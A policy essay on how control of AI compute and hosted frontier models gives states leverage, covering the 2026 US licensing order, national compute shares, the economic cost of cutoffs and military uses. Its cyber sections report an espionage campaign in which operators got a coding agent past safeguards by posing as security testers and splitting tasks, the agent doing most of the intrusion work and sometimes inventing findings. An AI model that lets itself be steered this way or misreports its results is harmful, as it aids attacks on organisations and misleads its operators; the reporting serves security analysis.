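# Cutting off foreign access to frontier AI: computing power as a source of state leverage

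## Computing power, hosted AI models and who controls them

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. American and Chinese companies build almost all of them. People elsewhere mostly use them over the internet, sending requests to computers that somebody else owns, often in another country. A government with authority over the companies that run those computers may be able to make them stop serving foreigners. The United States came close to doing this in June 2026, when it required the developer Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody.

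A cutoff is a state measure that ends or restricts foreign use of frontier AI models or the chips that run them. Its reach depends on who operates each part of the infrastructure, where that part is located, and which government can give the operator orders.

### Training, inference and weights

An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Computing these weights is called training, and it takes thousands of AI chips working in step for weeks or months. The processing power of those chips is usually called "compute". *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes a fairly small training run in which a South Korean group led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion weights, on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200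 chips. The main part of the run lasted about 73 days.

Inference means running a finished model to answer a request or do a task. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) explains that an operator cannot easily move a training run elsewhere because its chips have to exchange results constantly. A finished model is easier to place because the operator can run copies at many sites, and has reason to keep some near users so that answers come back fast. Developers sometimes use different hardware for training and inference. The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia, and TechNode (2026) reported that it means to use them for inference and has no current plans to train on them.

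Whoever holds a model's weights and has enough chips can run it. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud company's, and users only send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and adapt them without "ongoing dependence on a centralized provider" (Gomes, 2026, *The Open-Weight Paradox*). A government can have a hosted model switched off within days, but it cannot recall weights already stored abroad. The holders of those weights still need chips to use them.

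### One request, from the user to the chip

Governments claim authority over a data centre on two main grounds. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) apply both principles to data centres in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* and warn that claiming authority does not guarantee control. Several governments can claim authority over the same site, and what each can achieve depends on its power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and international agreements.

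Suppose a clerk at an insurance company in Nairobi asks the assistant in the firm's claims software to summarise a hospital report. The software's Kenyan developer has no model of its own, so the software sends the question and the report to an American one. Kenya can regulate both the insurer and the developer. The US government has no such direct authority over them, so in practice it has to reach them through their suppliers.

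The software company may get its access from a reseller, a firm that buys model use in bulk and sells it on. If the reseller is in Singapore, it has to obey Singapore's government. The American supplier may know the reseller's name but nothing about the insurer.

The next part is an account, under which a provider accepts requests and sends bills. The program attaches a secret key to each request, and the provider checks that the key belongs to a valid account. The model's developer or a cloud company keeps the account. Both are American in this example, so the US government can order them to close it, whatever country the customer is in. But the account identifies only whoever signed up, here the software company or the reseller, and not the clerk.

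The request then reaches a cloud platform, run by a company that rents out the computers in its data centres. The large American clouds all offer models from developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic alongside open-weight ones, according to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. A government that wants to keep a model from a customer can therefore direct its rules at the developer, the cloud company or both.

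The developer sets the terms of use for the model itself, meaning a copy of the weights in the memory of a group of chips, and the developer's home state can change those terms by order. If the Kenyan company had picked an open-weight model, only the cloud company could refuse the request.

Say, finally, that the chips are in Ireland. Ireland has territorial power over the building, while the United States has authority over the American cloud company that runs it. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins, points out that American law already uses this kind of authority, since the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets investigators issue warrants for data that US companies hold, wherever the data centre is. The chips themselves also have ties to the United States and Taiwan. Nvidia, an American company, probably designed them, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, almost certainly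 made them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

Kenya controls only its own end of the supply chain. It can block the service within its borders, but it cannot make anyone abroad keep supplying it. It is harder to say which link a foreign government would do best to cut, because cutting each one would affect a different set of users.

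### How much compute each country has

Estimates of national shares of computing power need a common unit because chips differ widely in speed. Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of the Nvidia H100, a chip from 2023, and multiplying by the number of chips.

The shares depend on how the chips are grouped. Epoch AI has published three relevant analyses. *Geopolitics of AI* estimates the shares by the country where the chips ended up, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* covers the share that Chinese companies own, and a separate analysis covers the five largest American owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. An older count, which Gomes summarises, included only large clusters of AI chips.

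| What the estimate counts | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute acquired since 2022, by location | 72% | about 10% | Epoch AI |
| AI compute at the end of 2025, by nationality of owner | at least 71% (five companies) | just over 5%, without smuggled chips | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Performance of known AI clusters in 2025, by location | about 75% | about 15% | Gomes |

The most widely quoted figure, from CNAS, is that 90% of the computing power needed for frontier AI is in the United States and China. CNAS updated its index in August 2026, but its footnote for this figure leads to a data note that Konstantin Pilz and colleagues published at Epoch AI in June 2025, which Gomes also cites. The study behind that note, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes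 the distribution as broadly representative, which may well be right, but the 90% is an extrapolation from the sites that happened to be public.

Epoch AI's newer location estimate uses customs records and relies on nearly all advanced AI chips passing through Taiwan for packaging. It puts the two countries' combined share at 82%. The drop from 90% does not show that the rest of the world has caught up, because the methods differ too much. I expect the customs figure to be the better guide, since it does not depend on which sites companies chose to publicise.

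The combined figure for the two countries also hides how unequal they are. The American share by location is about seven times the Chinese one, and it is growing. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports from the same Epoch AI data that the United States accounted for 78% of new AI compute in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only about 10% of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips and export controls bar it from the best ones.

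The 5% figure for Chinese owners understates the compute available to them. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total compute. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which ownership counts leave out.

### Compute North, Compute South and Compute Desert

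For most governments, the shares of the two leaders matter less than whether their own country has any suitable chips. In a 2024 study, Lehdonvirta and colleagues listed every "cloud region" that six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, offered in October 2023. A region is a cluster of linked data centres that a customer can choose by location. They recorded whether customers could rent Nvidia's V100 (from 2017), A100 (from 2020) or H100 chips in each region. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries had at least one of these chips.

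Lehdonvirta and colleagues sorted the world into three groups:

- **Compute North**: the United States, China and 15 others, including Japan, India, France and the United Kingdom, with A100s or H100s, the chips suited to training.
- **Compute South**: 13 countries, among them Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, with only V100s, which are slow for training but adequate for inference.
- **Compute Desert**: every other country, with no AI chips in these public clouds.

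A country's group affects what its government can regulate. A government in the Compute North can set conditions on training at home. One in the Compute South can decide which models run on local machines, and one in the Compute Desert depends on services that foreigners develop and run abroad. Cloud specialists interviewed for the study attributed the pattern partly to economies of scale. Few customers train large models, so a cloud company benefits from putting its best chips in a few places, and developers elsewhere can send their training work there with little loss of speed. Inference chips are spread more widely because users notice delays.

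The census counted regions and chip types, not the number of chips, and it left out Google's own processors, private clusters and state supercomputers. As a result, some of its classifications look odd. It put Finland in the Compute Desert, although the country hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD processors. It put Taiwan, where TSMC makes the world's AI chips, in the Compute South. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a later count by the Oxford researchers, which found 225 cloud regions. Of these, 132 had AI chips. They were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips for training. More of the countries with AI chips can now train on them, but most of the world still has none in the clouds surveyed.

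### Horinger and Colossus 2

Even within the Compute North, the gap in scale is very large. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compare one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei does not publish the number of chips at Horinger, so Cottier and Bye estimated it using satellite images. They identified the cooling units on and around each building, estimated how much heat these could remove, and from that derived how much electricity the computers inside could draw. They judged which buildings were running by looking for moving fans and water vapour above the cooling towers. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were in the racks.

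They estimated that Horinger had about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 had about 14 times as much capacity, and the gap has since widened. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a page from late November 2026, puts the Tennessee site at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, about 18 times the estimate for Horinger. Even the top of Horinger's interval is less than a tenth of that figure.

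China has enough electricity for such sites but too few good chips. Huawei's 910C does about three-quarters of the work of Nvidia's H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 do about two and a half times as much as an H100. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Somala and Bye's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will have the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028. Two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed Horinger, but neither comes close to Colossus 2.

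### Why "who controls it?" can have three answers

Colossus 2 also shows that companies can use chips they don't own. SpaceXAI owns the chips, and Anthropic, Cursor and Reflection use them alongside it. But the site's location, owner and chip designer are all American, so the US government has a hold on it through all three. At Horinger, all three are Chinese, and Washington can affect the site only indirectly, by restricting the foreign memory and manufacturing equipment that Huawei would need for better chips.

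*人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), a paper from Oxford and Aalto universities, proposes asking three things about a country: how much AI compute is on its territory, which countries the data centres' owners come from, and which countries the chip vendors come from. The answers often differ. The Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which CNAS lists as operational with more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, is in the United Arab Emirates and sponsored by its government. But Oracle, an American company, operates the cloud service, and Nvidia is also American.

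Each of these ties gives a government a different power. The Emirates can inspect the building or close it. The United States can order Oracle to refuse a customer, even after the chips are installed. Its hold over Nvidia is weaker once the chips have arrived, because it can then block only later shipments. Richardson and colleagues therefore see operators as a complement to export controls. Of the data centre projects they found outside the United States, American companies operate about half by value. A host country that builds its own infrastructure may only shift its dependence to chip suppliers. CNAS found Nvidia chips in 45% of the national infrastructure projects it tracks.

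Liu and Turobov (2026) conclude in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a company's headquarters nor the location of its site is enough to establish government control. They link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain and Swiss territory to one, while Vietnamese companies hold one position and Vietnam's territory hosts four. If the United States ordered Oracle to cut off a service in Abu Dhabi and the Emirati government ordered it to keep the service running, the outcome would depend on which government could harm Oracle more for disobeying, and on whether local staff could run the machines without Oracle.

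## What a country gains economically from frontier AI, and would lose without it

Cutting a country off from frontier AI gives the host state leverage only if the loss harms that country. How much harm it does depends on where the economic gains from AI come from, which researchers disagree about. Some treat AI chips as a supply of labour, so that a country with more chips has, in effect, more workers. Others think the gains go to the countries that use AI most widely, regardless of who owns the chips or builds the best model.

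### Chips as a supply of labour

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, expect AI infrastructure to "shape the global balance of power". The economic argument for this starts from inference. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, such as writing a program, running it and fixing whatever fails, and it spends tokens at every step. Chips can produce only so many tokens per second, which limits how many agents can work at the same time:

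> agents running at once = total tokens per second ÷ tokens per second per agent

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, assumes that a "digital employee", or AI agent, writes about 57.6 million tokens in a 160-hour month, which is 100 tokens per second. It also assumes that cloud companies use half their capacity on average, because they need the rest for peaks in demand. Suppose the chips serving a country can produce a billion tokens per second. At half use they produce 500 million, enough for five million agents. If four-fifths of the chips belong to foreign companies that stop serving the country, only one million agents remain, a faster loss than a human workforce would normally suffer.

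The post estimates that there were 6.8 million digital employees worldwide in early 2026. If they were distributed in proportion to Epoch AI's estimates of the compute located in each country, the United States would have about 4.9 million, China 0.7 million and all other countries together 1.2 million.

These numbers are rough, mainly because nobody knows how many tokens make up a day's work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put the figure for 2025 at about seven million. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day by an estimate of the number a person reads, thinks and writes in a day. The result covers only tasks that AI could already do, so a digital worker may be able to draft a contract but not negotiate it.

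The supply of AI chips is growing quickly. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that currently limits AI chip production, to estimate how many chips the industry could make and how many agents those chips could run. They found that two years of production could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. At that scale, agents could work more hours than all American knowledge workers do now, although slow data centre construction might delay this.

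A country's share of AI chips is only a rough guide to its share of the capacity to run AI agents. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity grew much faster than raw 8-bit compute, which rose 2.6-fold. The H100-equivalent measures 8-bit compute, so it may overstate how many agents countries that rely on older chips can run.

The formula also stops at the number of agents, without reaching output. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation of AI's effect on the world economy, adds the missing steps in three modules:

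1. **AI development.** Investment in chips and research produces "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. **Automation.** The effective compute spent on training and inference determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many digital workers are available for each.
3. **The wider economy.** Human workers, digital workers and capital together produce output, and the economy reinvests part of it in AI.

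In GATE, more compute leads to more output, which pays for more compute. A country shut out of this loop would fall further behind each year. But GATE cannot show how far, because it models the world as one economy with a single planner, not as separate countries that could cut each other off. It also uses a fixed list of tasks and assumes that they are automated by a simple rule as effective compute grows, and people who doubt that compute is economic power mostly doubt that rule.

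### The argument from adoption

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives historical grounds for doubt in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that countries pulled ahead in past industrial revolutions by spreading a general-purpose technology through many industries, and that leading the most advanced sector mattered less. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States overtook its rivals because it trained large numbers of engineers who could put machine tools to work in ordinary factories.

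Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between improving models, building useful products on them, and changing how people work to take advantage of those products. Models can improve in months, but organisations may take decades to change, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

Current adoption fits this view fairly well. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, finds that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. In a July 2026 interview with the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, divided firms into three groups. Some are less productive for now because their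 staff spend time learning to use AI, with little to show for it yet. Most have not adopted AI on any scale. Perhaps 10% have worked out how to use it and gain a lot from it. He added that firms use only a small part of what existing models can do.

If that is right, a lead of a few months at the frontier is worth little, and a country that loses the best model but keeps a decent one can carry on much as before. Cutoffs can still do harm, because the adoption argument depends on a country being able to get the technology and keep it. No foreign government could switch off a machine tool once a factory had installed it, but access to a hosted model can end overnight. The countries that have gained the most from adoption, by building hosted models into their offices, hospitals and banks, would also lose the most in a cutoff. The adoption argument is therefore a reason to place less value on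 owning the best model and more on having secure access to an adequate one.

### What the gains amount to so far

The host country gains partly from building data centres, whether or not anyone uses them productively. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, estimated this gain with FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy. He compared the actual economy with one in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was above that trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP). But he assumed that 75% of it went on imports, which do not count towards American output. He found that the buildout had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom.

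Other estimates look larger. The St. Louis Fed, cited in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimates that AI-related investment contributed about one percentage point to American growth in the first three quarters of 2025. Much of the gap is probably because the estimates treat imports differently. Furman's *What If?* also warns that the FRB/US model tends to show small responses and can understate effects.

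The income from selling AI is also small. The blog post on digital employees puts the annualised revenue of the major providers at about $90 billion, which is under 0.3% of American GDP even if every dollar went to American companies.

None of this counts the work people do with AI, which is what foreign users would lose. That work should raise productivity, but the evidence that it has is thin. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points to total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The San Francisco Fed's version, which removes the effect of working the same people and machines harder, grew by just 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. Furman guessed in the Yicai interview that AI may have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity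 since 2019. Ilian Mihov, an economist at INSEAD, told Yicai that he could find no "AI miracle" in the data. The two may disagree less than they seem to, because an effect as small as Furman's estimate, spread over more than six years, would be very hard to see in national statistics.

Software is the best place to look for larger effects, since programmers took up AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combines data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code, with records of when they used AI tools. It compares developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not, over time. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

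The increase in software available to users was much smaller. Demirer and colleagues found that while commits rose 180%, the number of projects rose 50% and releases, which are finished versions that others can install, rose 30%. Four large app marketplaces had moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. People still had to decide what to build, check it and release it, and those steps had not sped up as much as writing code.

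Demirer and colleagues express this as an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. The effect on the compute argument is easy to see with the standard formula for such cases. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight (an assumption, for illustration), output is

> Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI effort (*A*) and human effort both start at 1, doubling *A* by running twice as many agents raises output by 21%. Even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%, because human effort becomes the bottleneck. But in a country that already depends on AI, halving *A* cuts output by 39%. The real fall would be smaller, because people would go back to doing some of the work themselves.

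Outside software, it is unclear whether saved time becomes output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed workers on how AI had changed their working time and their output. The two changes were almost uncorrelated (0.008), and 36.1% of users said their output had fallen. People are not very good at estimating their own output, but the survey is still a reason not to treat an hour saved as an hour's extra production.

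### What happened when users lost access

Studies of AI users are usually complicated by differences between people who choose to use AI and those who don't. An interruption in access avoids much of that problem because it affects all users at once. The most studied case is Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 1 April 2023 until late that month. This case is now mainly of historical interest because the models of the time were weak. In one test from that period, 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong.

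The best-known result from Italy's ChatGPT ban no longer stands. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared over 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. It reported that Italians with an organisational affiliation were about 50% less likely to publish a release in the first two business days of the ban, and then recovered. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used more than 36,000 users, added Spain and looked at four working days on either side of the ban. Experienced developers showed no overall change in output, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, perhaps because they no longer spent time on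 ChatGPT's mistakes.

*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban, following 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before it, the four weeks it lasted and four weeks afterwards. Losing ChatGPT reduced a combined measure of new projects, commits and proposed changes by 6.4%. The drop was largest among novices, which contradicts Kreitmeir and Raschky's finding on inexperienced developers. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference to the length of the study window, since software projects take longer than four days. Their study is the better guide to a cutoff of weeks or months because it covers a longer period.

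Both studies probably understate the effect a full cutoff would have had. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that the ban was short, that not every developer had used ChatGPT, and that some got round the block with virtual private networks. The ban also applied only to ChatGPT, so Italians could still use Claude, Bard and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot.

Investors reacted much more strongly than programmers did. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), found that shares of Italian firms more exposed to generative AI did about 9% worse during the ban than those of less exposed firms. It seems unlikely that a few weeks without a chatbot destroyed that much value. Investors may have feared a longer ban or stricter regulation, in which case the figure reflects expectations more than lost work.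 Another possible explanation, from the same researchers' later journal article, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, is that the ban affected the information available to the market. Italian financial analysts issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same firms.

The American order of June 2026 allowed a test with a far better model. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who lost Anthropic's Fable 5 for 19 days with 8,908 who used the company's Opus 4.8 throughout. The first group had named Fable 5 in 82.3% of their pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. That share fell to 0.9% during the suspension, when most switched to Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within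 seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect may be zero. The developers did not slow down either, opening 5.0 pull requests a day during the suspension, against 4.8 before the model's release.

This result is limited evidence. Developers were already merging more than 90% of their pull requests, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, the developers who wrote the pull requests merged 95% of them themselves, so a merge shows that a developer thought the work was done but is weak evidence of its quality. Fable 5 had also been available for only three days before the suspension, too short a time for anyone to depend on it. But Hua also found no gain from five ordinary model upgrades, after which the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). The most likely explanation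 is that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. The result is also a poor guide to the effects of a cutoff that removed every American model, because users would then have to fall back on models much weaker than Opus 4.8.

Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, examined a complete loss of AI service that lasted only hours. Wu compiled a register of 5,868 outages and other incidents at AI and related providers, and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a blockchain that publicly records both the release of trading programs and the trades they make. On the day of an eight-hour AI outage, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to 67% of its usual level. It was at 66% two days later, and then appeared to rebound. Over four days, the total was about 15% below usual. Programs already in operation kept trading as usual.

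Trading programs kept running because they do not call a language model while they trade; a call would take far too long. Software that calls a model whenever someone uses it, like the insurance assistant in Nairobi, would stop working immediately. But people may keep some of what they learned from AI. Wu cites research on customer-support staff who had used an AI assistant for several months and kept working at their faster pace when the assistant went down.

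### An illustrative loss

A simple calculation shows how these findings bear on a cutoff. Let *h* be the share of all work hours that AI affects, *s* the share of time it saves in those hours, and *f* the share of that gain that users keep by switching to a fallback model. The loss is then

> loss = h × s × (1 − f)

Suppose AI affects 20% of work hours and saves 15% of the time in them, for a gain of 3% of all work hours. If the fallback model provides 80% of that gain, users keep 2.4% and lose 0.6%. If output falls by the same percentage, a country that produces $1 trillion a year would lose about $500 million for each month of the cutoff.

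All three inputs are assumptions. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Lower value and loss | Higher value and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours affected | 20% | 10%: 0.3% | 40%: 1.2% |
| Time saved in those hours | 15% | 7.5%: 0.3% | 30%: 1.2% |
| Share of the gain that the fallback keeps | 80% | 0%: 3.0% | 95%: 0.15% |

The loss depends most on *f*, the share of the gain that the fallback keeps. Doubling or halving either of the other inputs doubles or halves the loss, but changing *f* can move the loss anywhere from zero to 3%. Small errors in *f* also have large effects. If the fallback keeps 70% of the gain rather than 80%, the loss rises by half, from 0.6% to 0.9%.

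Hua's results suggest that users who can switch to the next-best model from the same company would keep more than 80% of the gain. But Hua also cites an experiment on office work in which each year of model progress cut task time by about 8%. At that rate, a fallback that keeps 80% of the gain is about five months behind the frontier. A fallback a full year behind would keep only about half the gain, and the loss would be about 1.5%.

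The estimated loss is probably too large, because it assumes that all the time saved becomes output. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, releases rose only a sixth as much as commits. If only a sixth of the 3% gain in hours became output, AI would be adding 0.5% to output, the same as Furman's guess for the United States. Losing a fifth of that gain would reduce output by 0.1%.

Other omissions make the formula understate the loss. It leaves out the time firms need to change suppliers and test the replacement, and it counts agents only as a way to save people time. If agents come to do large amounts of work on their own, as Li and Bye think they could, the loss will depend on how many agents the country can still run. A fallback model that is nearly as good would then help little without the chips to run it at scale. Users may also have to bear the whole loss themselves. Woodward and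 Rogoyski note that businesses and governments in allied countries had no contractual remedy when they lost access in June 2026.

How long a country goes without frontier AI matters too, because the gains from AI are likely to grow. Furman expects American productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to about 2.5%. If AI accounted for all of the increase, a country with no AI would produce about 9% less per hour after ten years than one with full access. A country that could always use models one year behind the frontier would produce only about 1% less.

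## What armed forces and intelligence services gain from frontier AI

The economic losses from a cutoff would build up over months or years, but a country at war or under cyberattack could feel a military loss much sooner. AI can help armed forces and intelligence services in three ways: by attacking or defending computer networks, by sorting intelligence and proposing targets, and by speeding up research and logistics. A cutoff weakens them only in work that needs a model they cannot run themselves.

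### Breaking into networks

An attacker who wants an organisation's secrets has to find a way into its network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and work out which files are worth taking. Skilled people used to do all of this, and their number limited how many targets an intelligence service could attack at once. An AI agent that can do this work largely removes that limit.

Woodward and Rogoyski summarise a March 2026 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, on how well AI models carry out a simulated cyberattack on a company. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress. The best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps and got through more than half of the attack. A full attempt cost about £65, so £1 million would pay for about 15,000 attempts.

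No public model finished the attack, however. The models did badly at reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and at managing several processes at once. They also left traces that defenders could detect fairly easily.

Newer models soon went further. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports tests on two simulated networks. A later version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second attack, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten attempts.

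An attacker can try again after a failure, so a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. But the simulated networks had no active defences, and the models started with access to them. On a real network, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

Success also depends on how much compute the attacker can use. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens per attempt and expected that more would have helped. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, at the token budgets developers usually report, models fell well short of their potential on cyber tests, but much less so on two software engineering benchmarks. So an intelligence service with a good open-weight model still needs plenty of chips to get the most out of it.

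### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and made public that November. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

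The work went through six stages:

1. **Choosing targets.** The human operators picked the organisations.
2. **Mapping.** Claude catalogued each target's systems, working on several targets at the same time.
3. **Breaking in.** In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and using that code. An operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in.
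4. **Spreading.** Claude collected passwords and tested which other systems they opened. Operators approved access to the most sensitive ones.
5. **Taking data.** Claude searched a database and sorted the contents by intelligence value, which took two to six hours. An operator spent 5 to 20 minutes deciding what to take.
6. **Writing up.** Claude documented the intrusion so that another team could take over.

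Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. If each hour of Claude's work needs ten minutes of an operator's time, one person can supervise six intrusions at once. The operators probably saved less time than this suggests, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check everything. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded.

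The group relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, so the model gave it extra labour more than new techniques. A frontier model is useful for such work because it makes fewer mistakes over a long series of steps. However, an attacker does not need a hosted model and has good reason to avoid one, because the provider can monitor its activity and ban its accounts, as Anthropic did over about ten days. The group presumably took that risk because Claude was better than anything it could run privately. That may change as open-weight models improve, since China's Kimi K3 can already complete some simulated attacks.

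Safeguards on hosted models also slow attackers but don't reliably stop them. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, half of the participants who had AI help were refused at least once, and 40% of those refused had to follow up three or more times.

### Defending networks

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to find weaknesses, and may fix them first. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, in July 2025. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and the developers patched it before anyone used it. AISI also had frontier models look for weaknesses in a shared computing system, and one found a five-step way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data. The search cost less than £150 in tokens, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review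 would probably have missed the problem.

In Woodward and Rogoyski's account, Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, argued in 2017 that the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace depends on what it costs each side to build and manage a capable organisation. Those costs differ from one actor to another, so there is no single balance. A bank with a large security team may be well placed to resist an attacker who can easily get into a small hospital. Slayton therefore finds it too simple to assume, as people often do, that attackers have the advantage because they need only one way in while defenders have to guard everything.

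AI makes it easier for both attackers and defenders to find weaknesses in computer systems, but defenders also have to repair them, which means testing a patch, interrupting a service to install it and sometimes replacing old equipment. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that frontier models may already be finding weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them. A well-staffed defender can use AI to speed up repairs too, but one that is already behind will have even more to repair.

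Small models that an organisation runs itself can handle much routine monitoring. A frontier model helps in searching for unknown weaknesses, but most hospitals, utilities and local governments would have to use a hosted one because they have no suitable chips. In guidance summarised in Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*, the NCSC advises users of hosted models to consider where the model runs and which country's laws apply to it. The NCSC also expects that keeping up with frontier AI will almost certainly be critical to cyber resilience over the next decade.

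### Maven in the Iran war

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main software for intelligence analysis and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, credits it with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That was about ten times what had been possible before Maven. The total reached 13,000 by the end of the first month, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, which works out to a little over 400 targets a day after the first day.

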